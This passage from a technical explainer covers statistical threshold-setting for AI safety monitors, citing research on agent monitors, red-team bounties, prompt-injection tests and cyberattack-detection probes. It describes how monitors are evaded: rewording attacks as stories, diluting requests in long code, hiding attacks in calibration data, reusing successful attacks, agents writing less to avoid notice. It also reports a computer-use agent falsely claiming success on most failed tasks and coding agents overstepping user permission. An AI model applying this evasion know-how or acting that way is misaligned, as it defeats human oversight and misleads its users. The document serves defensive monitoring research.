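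Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets and, for each one, chose a threshold that met a 5% target for the false-alarm rate on that same data. About half of the thresholds had a true rate above 5%. Cross-validation, which measures the rate on one part of the data at a time and averages the results, did no better. The rank rule kept the true rate within the target at least 95% of the time.

When the target false-alarm rate is small, the choice of confidence bound greatly affects how many runs are needed. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses a bound that holds at every threshold at once. It adds √(log(2/delta)/(2n)) to the measured rate, which is 4.3 percentage points for 1,000 runs at 95% confidence. To certify a 1% false-alarm rate, the company would need more than 18,000 runs with this bound, compared with 299 with the rank rule.

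Exchangeable runs are enough for the average guarantee, but Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that extra confidence also requires the runs to be independent. Suppose the company's 1,000 runs come from 20 customers, and each customer's runs get similar scores. The effective sample size for predicting the false-alarm rate across all customers is then closer to 20 than to 1,000. Taking one run from each of many randomly chosen customers would restore independence.

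### How many harmless runs are enough

The most cautious threshold the rank rule can choose is the highest calibration score. It fails if all n runs happen to score below c, which has probability (1 − alpha)^n. For this to be at most delta,

n ≥ log(delta) / log(1 − alpha)

With alpha and delta both at 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the company needs 59 independent harmless runs. For a 1% false-alarm rate at the same confidence, it needs 299 runs. The average guarantee requires only n ≥ 1/alpha − 1, because with fewer runs the rank k would exceed n.

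| False-alarm target | Runs for the average guarantee | Runs for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.0005% | 199,999 | 599,145 |

The last row uses a rate of five in a million. At that rate, half the company's alarms would be real if the monitor caught five of the ten daily attacks.

These are minimums, and a threshold set from so few runs is higher than necessary. With 59 runs, t is the highest score and the average false-alarm rate is 1/60, or 1.7%, although the company was willing to accept 5%. With 1,000 runs, the rank rule can lower t until the average rate is 3.9%, so the monitor may catch attacks it would otherwise have missed.

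A monitor with too few calibration runs should be reported as having no valid threshold. Setting t so high that nothing exceeds it would meet every false-alarm target, but the monitor would detect nothing. Gao declined to set a threshold for a 10% false-alarm rate from 23 independent harmless tasks because that was too few. Even with the threshold at their highest score, there is a 9% chance that more than a tenth of all harmless tasks would score above it.

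Coarse scores can stop a monitor from raising any alarms, even when there is plenty of data. Huang and colleagues trained 48 versions of their monitor and set each one's threshold for 10% false alarms. Of these, 25 raised no alarms on the test runs, because so many successful calibration runs had the highest possible score that the threshold had to be set above it. One version, on a different set of tasks, detected 83.7% of failures with 8.8% false alarms. The researchers also found that comparing scores at too low a numerical precision turned some ties into alarms, which raised the false-alarm rate.

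With very small targets, attacks hidden in the calibration data can also set the threshold too high. The company would probably take 599,145 calibration runs from live traffic without reviewing them all. At ten attacks per million runs, about six would be attacks. If one of those six has the highest score, it sets the threshold, and the monitor then misses every attack that scores no higher. Auditing the highest-scoring calibration runs and removing any attacks should fix most of this, and it takes only a few reviews.

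### Tests on language models' answers

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) tested both selection rules on answers that a monitor scored while the model wrote them. The monitor outputs the probability that the answer so far is safe and raises an alarm when this probability falls too low. Subtracting the probability from 1 gives a suspicion score, which triggers an alarm when it rises above t. A safe answer or conversation counted as a false alarm if its score crossed the threshold at any point.

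One set of tests used mathematics problems, where "unsafe" meant wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of them and the much weaker Mistral-7B solved 26%. A model trained to judge mathematical reasoning scored each step. Two other data sets contained harmful text. FineHarm has single exchanges, and a small model fine-tuned on its training examples scored them. Anthropic's red-teaming data has longer conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers. For these, Schirmer and colleagues used Llama Guard, an off-the-shelf safety classifier.

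They compared conformal risk control and an upper-confidence-bound rule with two versions of a more elaborate monitor, the e-valuator. It learns how the scores of good and bad answers typically develop, then tracks how well an answer's scores fit the bad pattern divided by how well they fit the good one. The "anytime" version raises an alarm when this ratio reaches 1/alpha, which is 20 for a 5% target. The "PAC" (probably approximately correct) version uses another set of good answers to set a lower cutoff.

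False alarms stayed within the target except on Mistral's mathematics, where only the anytime e-valuator exceeded its 5% and 10% targets. In theory, its guarantee is exact only if the ratio is exact, and here the monitor had to estimate the ratio from data.

On mathematics, the e-valuators detected somewhat more wrong answers, although at small targets the anytime version did so partly by exceeding its false-alarm limit. The upper-confidence-bound rule did about as well as the PAC version. Conformal risk control detected more than the upper-confidence-bound rule, as expected, because its threshold is less strict. The two simple rules raised their correct alarms about halfway through an answer, much earlier than the e-valuators. This timing comparison somewhat favours the simple rules because it averages only over the answers each monitor caught, so a monitor that also catches late errors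 will have a longer average delay.

Detection depended more on the score than on the rule. On FineHarm, detection was close to 100%, and the simple rules did best. On the red-teaming conversations, where the score came from Llama Guard, detection stayed below 80% for every monitor, and the PAC e-valuator did best. Schirmer and colleagues attribute the gap to the fine-tuning, which is plausible, although the data sets also differ in length and in the kinds of harm they contain.

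A test on Mistral's answers to math problems gives cleaner evidence, because only the score changed. It compared a trained judge's score with one that needed no judge and was based on Mistral's confidence in the words it generated. Both had the same false-alarm guarantee, but with false alarms near 30%, the judge's score detected more than 90% of wrong answers and the other detected about half.

These results are good evidence that the guarantee holds when its assumption is true. The calibration and test answers came from the same data sets, so the assumption was close to true by design. The test of the two scores used targets from 5% to 50%, which are far too high for the company's million runs a day.

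### Alarms for computer-use agents

*CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) applied a high-confidence rule to an agent that operates a desktop computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. The agent attempted 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and fully solved 290. It ended by claiming success in 64 of the 71 tasks it failed, so its reports were a poor warning of failure.

CURA (Certified Runtime Alarms for Computer-Use Agents) computes six signals at each step, including how much the agent writes, how often it talks of trying another approach, and whether it keeps returning to the same screens. It combines them into a step score S and keeps a running total:

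W = max(0, previous W + S − 0.5)

Each suspicious step raises the total, W, and each ordinary step lowers it, though never below zero. The alarm sounds when W reaches the threshold, so a long series of mildly suspicious steps can trigger it even if no single step would.

Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using successful runs only. They started with a very high threshold and worked down through a fixed list. At each threshold, they used an exact binomial test to check whether few enough successful runs had raised an alarm to rule out a true false-alarm rate above alpha. They stopped at the first threshold that failed and kept the last one that passed. If none passed, they certified no threshold. Trying many thresholds doesn't weaken the 95% confidence, because the order is fixed and testing stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a threshold whose true false-alarm rate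 is too high only if the first such threshold on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The paper reports two sets of results that are easy to confuse. The figures in its abstract, 42.3% of failures detected with 6.6% false alarms, come from replaying the alarm on the same successful runs that set the threshold. For a fairer test, Kumar and colleagues randomly split the 290 successful runs into three parts 200 times. Each time, they fitted the signals on one part, set the threshold on the second and counted false alarms on the third.

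| Target | False alarms, same runs | Failures detected, same runs | False alarms, held-out runs | Failures detected, held-out test | Splits above target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.4% | 28.2% | 1.9% | 24% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 42.3% | 5.6% | 41% | 4.5% |
| 20% | 15.9% | 60.6% | 14.0% | 56% | 6.5% |

The last column gives the share of the 200 splits in which the false alarm rate on the third part exceeded the target. This share should be around 5% or less. The 6.5% is not much of a concern, because each test part was so small that chance could push its measured rate over the target. False alarms were rarer on held-out runs, probably because smaller calibration sets led to stricter thresholds.

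At a 5% target, the alarm caught about a quarter of failures. When it did sound, it gave useful notice. In the replay at the 10% target, half of the detected failures still had at least 31 steps to go. Kumar and colleagues also calibrated two much simpler alarms, one on the amount of text the agent wrote and the other on the number of steps it took, and these came fairly close. In the same-runs figures at the 10% target, CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures and each of the simpler alarms detected 24. At 5%, CURA detected 20 and the text-based alarm detected 19.

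CURA mostly missed failures that were quick and quiet. At the 10% target it detected 61% of the failures on tasks that involved several applications, where the agent tended to struggle for a long time. It detected two of nine failures in the web browser and none of five in the word processor and media player. The agent wasn't trying to avoid detection in any of these cases. Kumar and colleagues point out that an agent with a reason to hide could write less, avoid telltale phrases and finish quickly, and they don't claim that CURA would catch it.

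### Misses and changes in harmless traffic

A false-alarm guarantee doesn't limit how many attacks the monitor misses, as *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* notes about its own threshold. Requiring more confidence in the guarantee can increase misses. Raising the threshold t from the tenth-highest of 1,000 harmless scores to the fifth-highest, for example, makes the monitor miss any attack that scores between the two.

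The guarantee also applies to harmless runs as a whole, not to each group of customers. The company could meet a 1% target while security testers get false alarms on 20% of their harmless runs, if those runs are a small enough share of the total. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that setting a separate threshold for each group, using that group's own harmless runs, gives each group the average guarantee. The groups have to be few and large, because at 95% confidence and a 1% target each one needs at least 299 harmless runs of its own.

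The company can also lose the guarantee by using the calibration set to choose between monitors. If it calibrates two monitors on the same 1,000 runs and keeps whichever looks better on them, its choice depends on chance variation in those runs, and the proof no longer applies. It should choose the monitor on other data before calibrating.

The guarantee is most likely to fail when harmless traffic changes. When Kumar and colleagues replaced their agent's planning model with a stronger one and left the CURA threshold unchanged, the false-alarm rate tripled. They recommend recalibrating on successful runs after any such change. Adaptive conformal methods adjust t continually during deployment.

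The company would notice an increase in false alarms. Nearly every alarm is false, so the share of runs that raise an alarm is almost exactly the false-alarm rate. If an update to the agent raised that share from 1% to 3%, the company would see 30,000 alarms a day instead of 10,000. A change that lowers the scores of harmless runs is easier to overlook, because alarms become rarer. The threshold t is then higher than the target false-alarm rate requires, and the monitor misses attacks that a recalibrated threshold would catch.

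## Setting the threshold from red-team attacks

The company can measure false alarms only on harmless traffic and misses only on attacks. To limit misses, it has its red team attack the agent, scores the resulting runs, and sets t low enough to catch them. The strictest version of this rule puts t just below the score of the lowest-scoring attack, so that the monitor catches every attack the red team has tried.

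### The minimum-score rule

Suppose the red team supplies n attacks and then one more attack arrives. The monitor misses it only if it scores lower than all the others. If the n + 1 attacks are exchangeable, each is equally likely to be the lowest, so

P(miss) ≤ 1/(n + 1)

With 300 attacks, the expected miss rate is at most 0.33%. Ties can only lower this rate, because an attack that ties with the lowest-scoring one still scores above t.

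That figure is an average over all the sets of attacks the red team might have produced. For a bound that also covers most unlucky sets, the company can reuse the argument behind the 299 harmless runs that certify a 1% false-alarm rate. If the attacks are independent, the true miss rate exceeds a given level b with probability at most (1 − b)^n. Setting this to 5% gives

b = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

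The 3 is −log(0.05), rounded. With 300 attacks, the company can be 95% confident that the miss rate is below about 1%.

The rule doesn't account for false alarms, and each new attack can lower t but never raise it. Suppose again that harmless scores follow a bell curve and that attacks score three standard deviations higher on average. The last column below sets t at the score that a fraction 1/(n + 1) of attacks fall below, which is roughly the lowest score expected among n attacks.

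| Red-team attacks | Expected miss rate, at most | 95% bound on the miss rate | Typical false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3.2% | 9.5% | 12% |
| 300 | 0.33% | 1.0% | 39% |
| 3,000 | 0.033% | 0.10% | 66% |

With 300 attacks, the company would get about 390,000 false alarms a day, and a red team that found more attacks would push that number higher. The false-alarm rate also depends heavily on the monitor. If attacks scored six standard deviations above normal traffic instead of three, the rate with 300 attacks would be only 0.05%.

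A single mislabelled attack can also ruin the threshold. If an attack failed and the agent did only ordinary work, the run scores like harmless traffic and pulls t down into the middle of the normal range. Automatic graders don't reliably prevent this. Tehabsim and colleagues checked the labels from two well-known jailbreak benchmarks by hand and found that they did not reliably track actionable harm. Someone should therefore review the lowest-scoring attacks before setting the threshold. The reviewer may discard a run because it did no harm, but discarding one because of its low score breaks the guarantee.

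A less strict rule lets the monitor miss the r lowest-scoring attacks, with r fixed in advance. The expected miss rate is then at most (r + 1)/(n + 1). With n = 300 attacks and r = 3, this limit is 1.3%, and the 95% bound is about 2.6%. In the bell-curve example, the typical false-alarm rate falls from 39% to 22%.

### Are real attacks like the red team's?

Both bounds assume that real attacks come from the same source as the red team's, though they also hold if real attacks are simply no more likely to get low scores. Real attacks may not meet even this weaker condition, although red-teamers are trying to beat the monitor and many dangerous runs involve no such effort. The monitor in Anthropic's auto mode missed a larger share of real cases of overstepping than of synthetic data theft. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but wrongly treated something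 the user had said as permission. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite its history. Synthetic thefts probably contain fewer requests that could be mistaken for permission in this way.

Red-teamers and future attackers may also differ in skill. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that Anthropic built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red-teamers in a bounty programme looked for a single method that would extract detailed answers to eight test questions. Against one version of the system, they made 569,000 queries and found five methods that worked on more than five of the questions. None of the five methods got answers to all eight as detailed as an unprotected model would give. Expert red-teamers outside the programme did find methods that worked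 universally, though this took a lot of effort and automated tools. A threshold calibrated on the bounty attacks would have reflected the weaker group.

Even the comparison between versions is less certain than the large number of queries makes it seem. Red-teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the first system and one in 198,000 queries to the final one, a nearly fourfold drop in the rate. If both systems were equally easy to beat, there would still be about a 15% chance of finding at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities in the final system. That calculation treats queries as independent, but a red-teamer who spends a week refining one idea produces thousands of related queries.

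The red-teamers' aims also shaped which attacks they found. The programme counted an answer as harmful if it met at least half as many grading criteria as an unprotected model's answer, and rewarded methods that worked on many questions. An attacker who wants an answer to only one question could use a narrower method that a red-teamer might not have developed.

Red-teamers also stop for different reasons than attackers do. In the earlier programme that *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes, participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), but they could generally make only one submission and a second after feedback. Attackers have no such limit. The one serious vulnerability in the final system of Cunningham and colleagues took 30 hours to find, so a red-teamer who stopped after 20 hours would have contributed only failed attempts.

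Repeated attempts at the same attack add much less information than new attacks. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, had tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against each of three Claude models running in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. Counting each scenario once gives an upper bound of 4.1% on the share of scenarios that would succeed at least once in ten tries. If the 720 attempts were independent attacks, the upper bound on the success rate would be 0.4%.

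Neither figure bounds the monitor's miss rate. Without auto mode's safeguards, the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average because the models resisted them, so there were almost no successful attacks for the monitor to catch. Trajectory Labs had also tuned the attacks against a different Claude model, but a determined attacker would tune them against the one in use.

The same problem can go unnoticed in a large attack collection. Tehabsim and colleagues found that one of their twelve families consisted largely of a single request with different text attached, so they built a replacement with 850 distinct requests. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their monitors on about 7,000 exchanges, all from red-teamers whose work had not been used in training. Splitting the data by person prevents one red-teamer's habits from appearing in both the training and test data.

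Real attackers also reuse attacks that work. Suppose new attacks get past the monitor 0.5% of the time, which is well within the bound from 300 red-team attacks. An attacker who keeps trying new ones needs 200 attempts on average to find one that succeeds. If they then use it another 100 times, the monitor has missed 101 of 300 attacks, or 34%. The company can reduce this by suspending accounts that raise repeated alarms, but not by adjusting t alone.

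All these differences arise because red-teaming is a search. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) explains that deliberately searching for extreme failures reveals where and how a model fails, but not how probable failure is. The paper estimates that probability under a separately specified distribution of prompts, using twelve models that can be led into consuming excessive resources. Past traffic can supply such a distribution for ordinary use, but nobody has one for future attackers.

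### Estimating how many families are missing

Under the same assumption of exchangeability, the company can estimate how often the red team would come up with an entirely new family. Suppose it sorts 400 red-team attacks into families and finds that 12 of them are the only member of their family. The Good-Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

P(next attack is from an unseen family) ≈ 12/400 = 3%

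This is because, if we set aside one of the 400 attacks at random, its family is missing from the other 399 only if it is one of the 12 singletons, which has probability 12/400. If the attacks are exchangeable, the next attack to arrive has about the same chance of belonging to an unseen family. The estimate is rough because we could easily have seen 8 or 16 singletons by chance, which would give 2% or 4%.

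The 3% shouldn't be added to the bound from the minimum-score rule, because that bound already covers new families as long as the next attack arises in the same way as the others. Good-Turing is more useful for deciding whether to keep red-teaming. At 3%, about three of the next 100 attacks would come from families outside the first 400. If 200 of the 400 attacks had been singletons, about 50 of the next 100 would come from new families, which would be a much stronger reason to continue.

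The estimate also depends on how the company groups attacks into families. Broader families mean fewer singletons and a lower estimate. If every red-teamer submits each attack twice with slightly different wording, there are no singletons and the estimate is zero. The estimate is also zero if the red team uses only five methods, many times each.

The estimate describes the red team's habits, so it fails for an attacker with different ones. A foreign intelligence service might draw half its attacks from families that the company's red team would never think of, and the red team's 400 attacks would not reveal it. An attacker who adapts to the monitor would look for unseen families on purpose. The company could test whether the estimate holds for other attackers by hiring a second red team and measuring what share of its attacks fall outside the first team's families. If 30% do, the 3% estimate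 was badly wrong for the second team, and there is little reason to trust it for real attackers.

### Leaving out one family at a time

The company can also imitate an unsampled family by hiding one that it has. In leave-one-family-out testing, it sets t without one family, measures the miss rate on that family, repeats this for every family, and reports the worst result. Suppose it uses the minimum-score rule on four families:

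| Family left out | Its lowest score | Threshold just below | Miss rate on that family |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0% |
| B | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0% |
| C | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0% |
| D | 0.31 | 0.55 | 40% |

The average is 10%, but the company should report 40%, because the next new family could be like D. With the minimum-score rule, only the family containing the lowest-scoring attack can have misses, because when any other family is held out, that attack stays in the calibration set and keeps t low. With a less strict rule, or if the company retrains the monitor each time, several families can have misses.

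The final threshold would use all four families and be just below 0.31. If families were exchangeable, a fifth family would have a 1/5 probability of containing a new lowest score. With 12 families, the probability for the next one would be 1/13.

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* reports an encouraging test on system-prompt theft, in which the detector missed at most 0.1% of attacks from any left-out family. But the test covered only four families. If half of all possible families defeated the detector, it would still catch all four families in a random draw one time in 16. Treating each family as one independent draw, the company would need to test 59 families and detect all of them to be 95% confident that the monitor can handle 95% of families.

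The test is too easy when the threshold is calibrated on close relatives of the attack family left out. Of the twelve families that Tehabsim and colleagues used, three are variants of one method, each made with a different generator. If the company leaves out one of the three and calibrates on the other two, it learns little about how the threshold would perform against a new method, so it should leave out all three together.

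In 2024, Dang and colleagues ran an early, large test of this kind for thresholds. They combined three sets of images, two neural networks and four ways of scoring to get 24 monitors. They tested each monitor against nine threats, for 216 cases in total. Data on the threat under test no longer improved the thresholds when they mixed it with data on the other eight threats, because its examples had too little influence.

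The tuning goal also affected the results. Dang and colleagues first chose thresholds to maximise the F1 score, but in 116 of 864 experiments the resulting monitor rejected every image. They then tried two other approaches, one that balanced the data and one that used a different measure. In one example they examined closely, the eight substitute threats pushed the threshold too low under the first approach and too high under the second. This can't happen with the minimum-score rule, where additional attacks never raise t and a large family can't outweigh a small one, but the rule causes more false alarms.

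Tehabsim and colleagues also report results for each attack family, but they set their thresholds from harmless prompts. A test of Anthropic's auto mode comes closer to withholding attacks. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set that had succeeded and withheld a second set. Anthropic then strengthened the monitor, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. On the withheld set, the monitor caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

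That is good evidence that the changes also help against attacks outside the shared set. But the same organisation made both sets, so the test only covers new attacks from the same source. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as a miss rate on real traffic.

### Extrapolating beyond the lowest score

The minimum-score rule uses only the lowest attack score, but the scores just above it show how quickly attacks become rarer as scores fall. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, provides a way to estimate from that pattern the lowest score in a much larger set of attacks.

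The method that Jones and colleagues used for rare harmful answers works as follows:

1. Estimate the probability p that each of m test prompts produces a harmful answer.
2. Convert it to a risk score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest risk scores and plot each one against the logarithm of the fraction of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a fraction of 1/n, to forecast the highest score among n prompts.

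The straight line is an assumption about the tail of the distribution that many common distributions approximately satisfy. In the misuse tests, 72% of forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the actual value, across all test set sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the risk scores.

The company could apply the same idea to its lowest-scoring attacks. Suppose it fits a line to the ten lowest of 300 scores, and the predicted lowest score is 0.60 for 300 attacks and falls by 0.1 each time the number of attacks grows tenfold. At ten attacks a day, the company expects 3,650 a year, and the predicted lowest score among these is about 0.49. Setting t there instead of just below 0.60 would leave a margin for attacks that are rarer than any in the calibration set, provided they come from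 the same distribution.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) analyse when such forecasts go wrong. If the tail curves, the forecast can be too high or too low. If future inputs include a rare, risky kind that the test set lacks, the forecast tends to be too low, because the line describes only the common kinds. They tested eleven language models on real user prompts marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that an answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven, by a factor of about 60 in one example they picked to illustrate a large error.

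In another experiment, which controlled the rare kind of prompt, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts were much stronger attacks than the others. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Taking test prompts only from the mildest family and deployment prompts from the others made the mismatch worse and raised the squared forecast error from 3.08 to 13.83.

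Extending the line further makes even small mismatches matter. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that, in a large enough deployment, two distributions that are almost identical by standard measures can have extremes that lie arbitrarily far apart. For example, an attack family that makes up one attack in 100,000 hardly changes the distribution, but it could determine the lowest score among a million attacks.

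The proposed remedy is to retrain the model so that its extreme risks follow the line. In the password task, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Retraining also worked when test and deployment prompts came from different families, but it needed samples from the deployment families, so it can't be relied on for an attack family that nobody has sampled.

Testing each attack only once may be misleading, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave its most predictable answer, but 74% got at least one harmful answer when it answered each request 10,000 times.

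Sampling so many answers takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model to make harmful answers more common, sample from the copy, and weight each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. This lets them estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. The company could use the same approach to estimate how often a known attack would score at or below t. But Angell and colleagues also found that rewording a request, with no attempt to evade safeguards, could change its harm rate by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be far off for another.

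### Operating points chosen after red-teaming

Developers who set a threshold from red-team attacks can handle the false alarms by limiting what each alarm does. In the system that took 569,000 red-team queries, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage's threshold to flag the vast majority of attacks from Anthropic's internal red-teaming. This sent about 10% of traffic to a second, more computationally intensive monitor. They had set the second monitor's threshold from harmless traffic, to flag 0.1% of a public collection of user conversations. A false-alarm rate near 10% would be intolerable if each alarm blocked a user, but first-stage alarms only used more computing power.

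An attack gets through this system if either stage misses it. Even a perfect red-team bound on the first stage's miss rate would not bound the overall miss rate, because the second stage's threshold came from harmless traffic. The company would have to run the whole system on the red-team attacks to learn the overall rate.

Anthropic tuned the first stage of auto mode in a similar way, accepting more false alarms to catch more of the real cases of overstepping in its sample. The miss rate measured on those same cases is therefore probably too low. The sample is also small. The two stages together missed nine of 52 cases, which is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%, even if future cases resemble these.

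When a second stage isn't enough, a developer can block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a safety margin. Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model released in June 2026, had a larger margin against cyberattack requests than any earlier Anthropic model. Researchers at Amazon still found a way past its safeguards, though Anthropic says it gave access only to routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies only to that technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

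Anthropic initially set the boundary for biology so broadly that Fable 5 blocked almost every question on the subject and passed it to a less capable model. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), a retrained classifier had cut these handovers by about 85%. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmless uses and trained the classifier on new examples, so both the boundary and the monitor had changed. Anthropic gives less detail about misses, saying that it checked that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful requests and on research that could serve harmful ends. The boundary at launch had protected against unsampled biology attacks by blocking nearly the whole subject. Each harmless use that Anthropic then allowed made the safeguard depend more on the classifier's ability to recognise attacks.

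## Evidence on how thresholds fail to transfer

A threshold can meet both its targets on the calibration set and miss them badly in use, for three main reasons. The calibration set may have too few cases to determine a threshold. Attacks may get the same scores as harmless runs, so that no threshold separates them. Scores may also change between calibration and use, leaving the threshold in the wrong place. Gao treats these as separate problems in an audit of agent monitors, because a remedy for one often doesn't help with the others.

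Counting cases is enough to reveal a shortage of them, but overlapping scores and a misplaced threshold are harder to tell apart. Suppose the company offers its coding agent to new customers, and all their runs, including attacks, score 0.3 lower than before. At t = 0.8 the monitor now raises hardly any alarms and misses nearly every attack, but moving t to 0.5 restores the old rates of 1% false alarms and 50% detection. Now suppose that only the attacks score 0.3 lower. The false-alarm rate stays at 1%, so the company notices nothing, but many attacks now score in the range where harmless runs are common. Lowering t enough to catch them would also cause many more false alarms.

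If the company has labelled cases of the new kind, it can tell the two problems apart by trying every threshold on those cases. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) did this for monitors that detect unsafe requests about pictures. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on one benchmark produced up to 79.5% on another. With the threshold reset for the second benchmark, the monitors detected only 6.4% to 14.4% of unsafe cases. Even with the best threshold, chosen using that benchmark's labels, they detected at most 14.8%, while monitors trained on that benchmark detected 34.4% to 88.9%. Moving t did not help because the monitors had learned to rank the first benchmark's hazards and could not rank the second's.

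### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that Gemini 2.5 Flash already computes, so running them takes very little extra compute. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short prompts, because storing the activations of very long prompts takes a lot of space.

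The researchers fixed each threshold on a validation set that contained only short attacks and short, harmless non-coding prompts. The test set was much more varied, with short coding prompts, harmless security questions that resemble attacks, conversations that become malicious over several turns, and known jailbreaks. It also had long prompts, where the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). In the long attacks, a harmful request came before, after or in the middle of a large amount of code. For a final group, which they call adaptive red-teaming, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each short attack as a story.

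The rule was to choose the t that minimises a weighted average of error rates:

Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

False alarms on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, misses had a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions had a weight of 2. The validation set contained no such security questions, so the 2 had no influence on t. It mattered only when the researchers used the same weights to compare monitors on the test set. In effect, they chose t to minimise

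(50 × false-alarm rate + 5 × miss rate) / 55

Lowering t is then worthwhile only if detection rises by more than ten percentage points for each extra point of false alarms. For the company with a million runs a day, one point of false alarms is about 10,000 alarms, and ten points of detection is one of the ten daily attacks. Under this rule, the company would accept up to 10,000 more false alarms to catch one more attack.

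| Monitor | False alarms, short traffic | False alarms, long traffic | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% | 47.56% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% | 43.39% |
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% | 38.52% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% | 42.46% |
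| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 1.34% | 35.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 6.06% | 20.65% |

The mean linear probe scores every token and takes the average. A harmful request of 100 tokens inside 900,000 tokens of code contributes about 1/9,000 of that average, so a long attack scores almost the same as the code alone. The probe missed 13.69% of short attacks and 99.13% of long ones. Because of the averaging, the scores of long attacks and harmless code probably overlapped, though error rates at one threshold can't prove it.

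The MultiMax probe has several scoring units, called heads, and adds up the highest score each head gives anywhere in the prompt. Extra code therefore can't dilute an attack, and the 20-head version missed no long attacks. But its false-alarm rate was 1.12% on short traffic and 82.14% on long traffic. The rate probably rises because, as in agent runs with many steps, a longer prompt gives harmless tokens more chances to score high. Other probes that took the highest score had false-alarm rates of about 2% to 44% on long traffic.

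The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further work averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. Averaging makes one odd token less likely to trigger an alarm, and using the highest average prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting an attack. This fixed both long-prompt errors without training on long prompts. Training an ordinary attention probe on long prompts worked about as well, but took 22 times the resources of training it on short ones.

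Neither repair helped much with reworded attacks. The selected probe missed 8.58% of the short attacks but 42.46% of those written as stories. Both sets requested the same kinds of harm, and an automated check confirmed that the model's answers to the stories were harmful. The attention probe trained on long prompts still missed 35.50%. Both probes also missed more than a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to act as the monitor, did better than the probes on rewritten attacks but still missed about a fifth.

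Thresholds still worked after some changes in the data. Kramár and colleagues set theirs on harmless prompts unrelated to coding, yet false alarms on short coding prompts stayed below 2% for every probe. The validation set was less reliable for choosing between versions of a probe. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error, but another version often did much better on the test set. They suggest that a better mix of validation data might have led them to choose that version.

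### Gao's audit of agent monitors

Gao compared three monitors in each of four settings. One used only text and other visible information, one used only the model's activations, and one combined them. Gao set thresholds with the same kind of rank rule as Tong and colleagues, at 95% confidence, then applied them unchanged to test data. The table gives the results for the combined monitors.

| Setting | Event to predict | Harmless calibration cases | AUROC | Detected at 5% target | Detected at 10% target | False alarms at 10% target |
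|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | The request is high-stakes | 69 | 0.957 | 64% | 74% | 2.3% |
| LASR | The model will refuse | 372 | 0.935 | 72% | 78% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo | The agent will obey an injected instruction | 100 | 0.799 | 3% | 58% | 20.0% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | The agent will fail its task | 23 | 0.871 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

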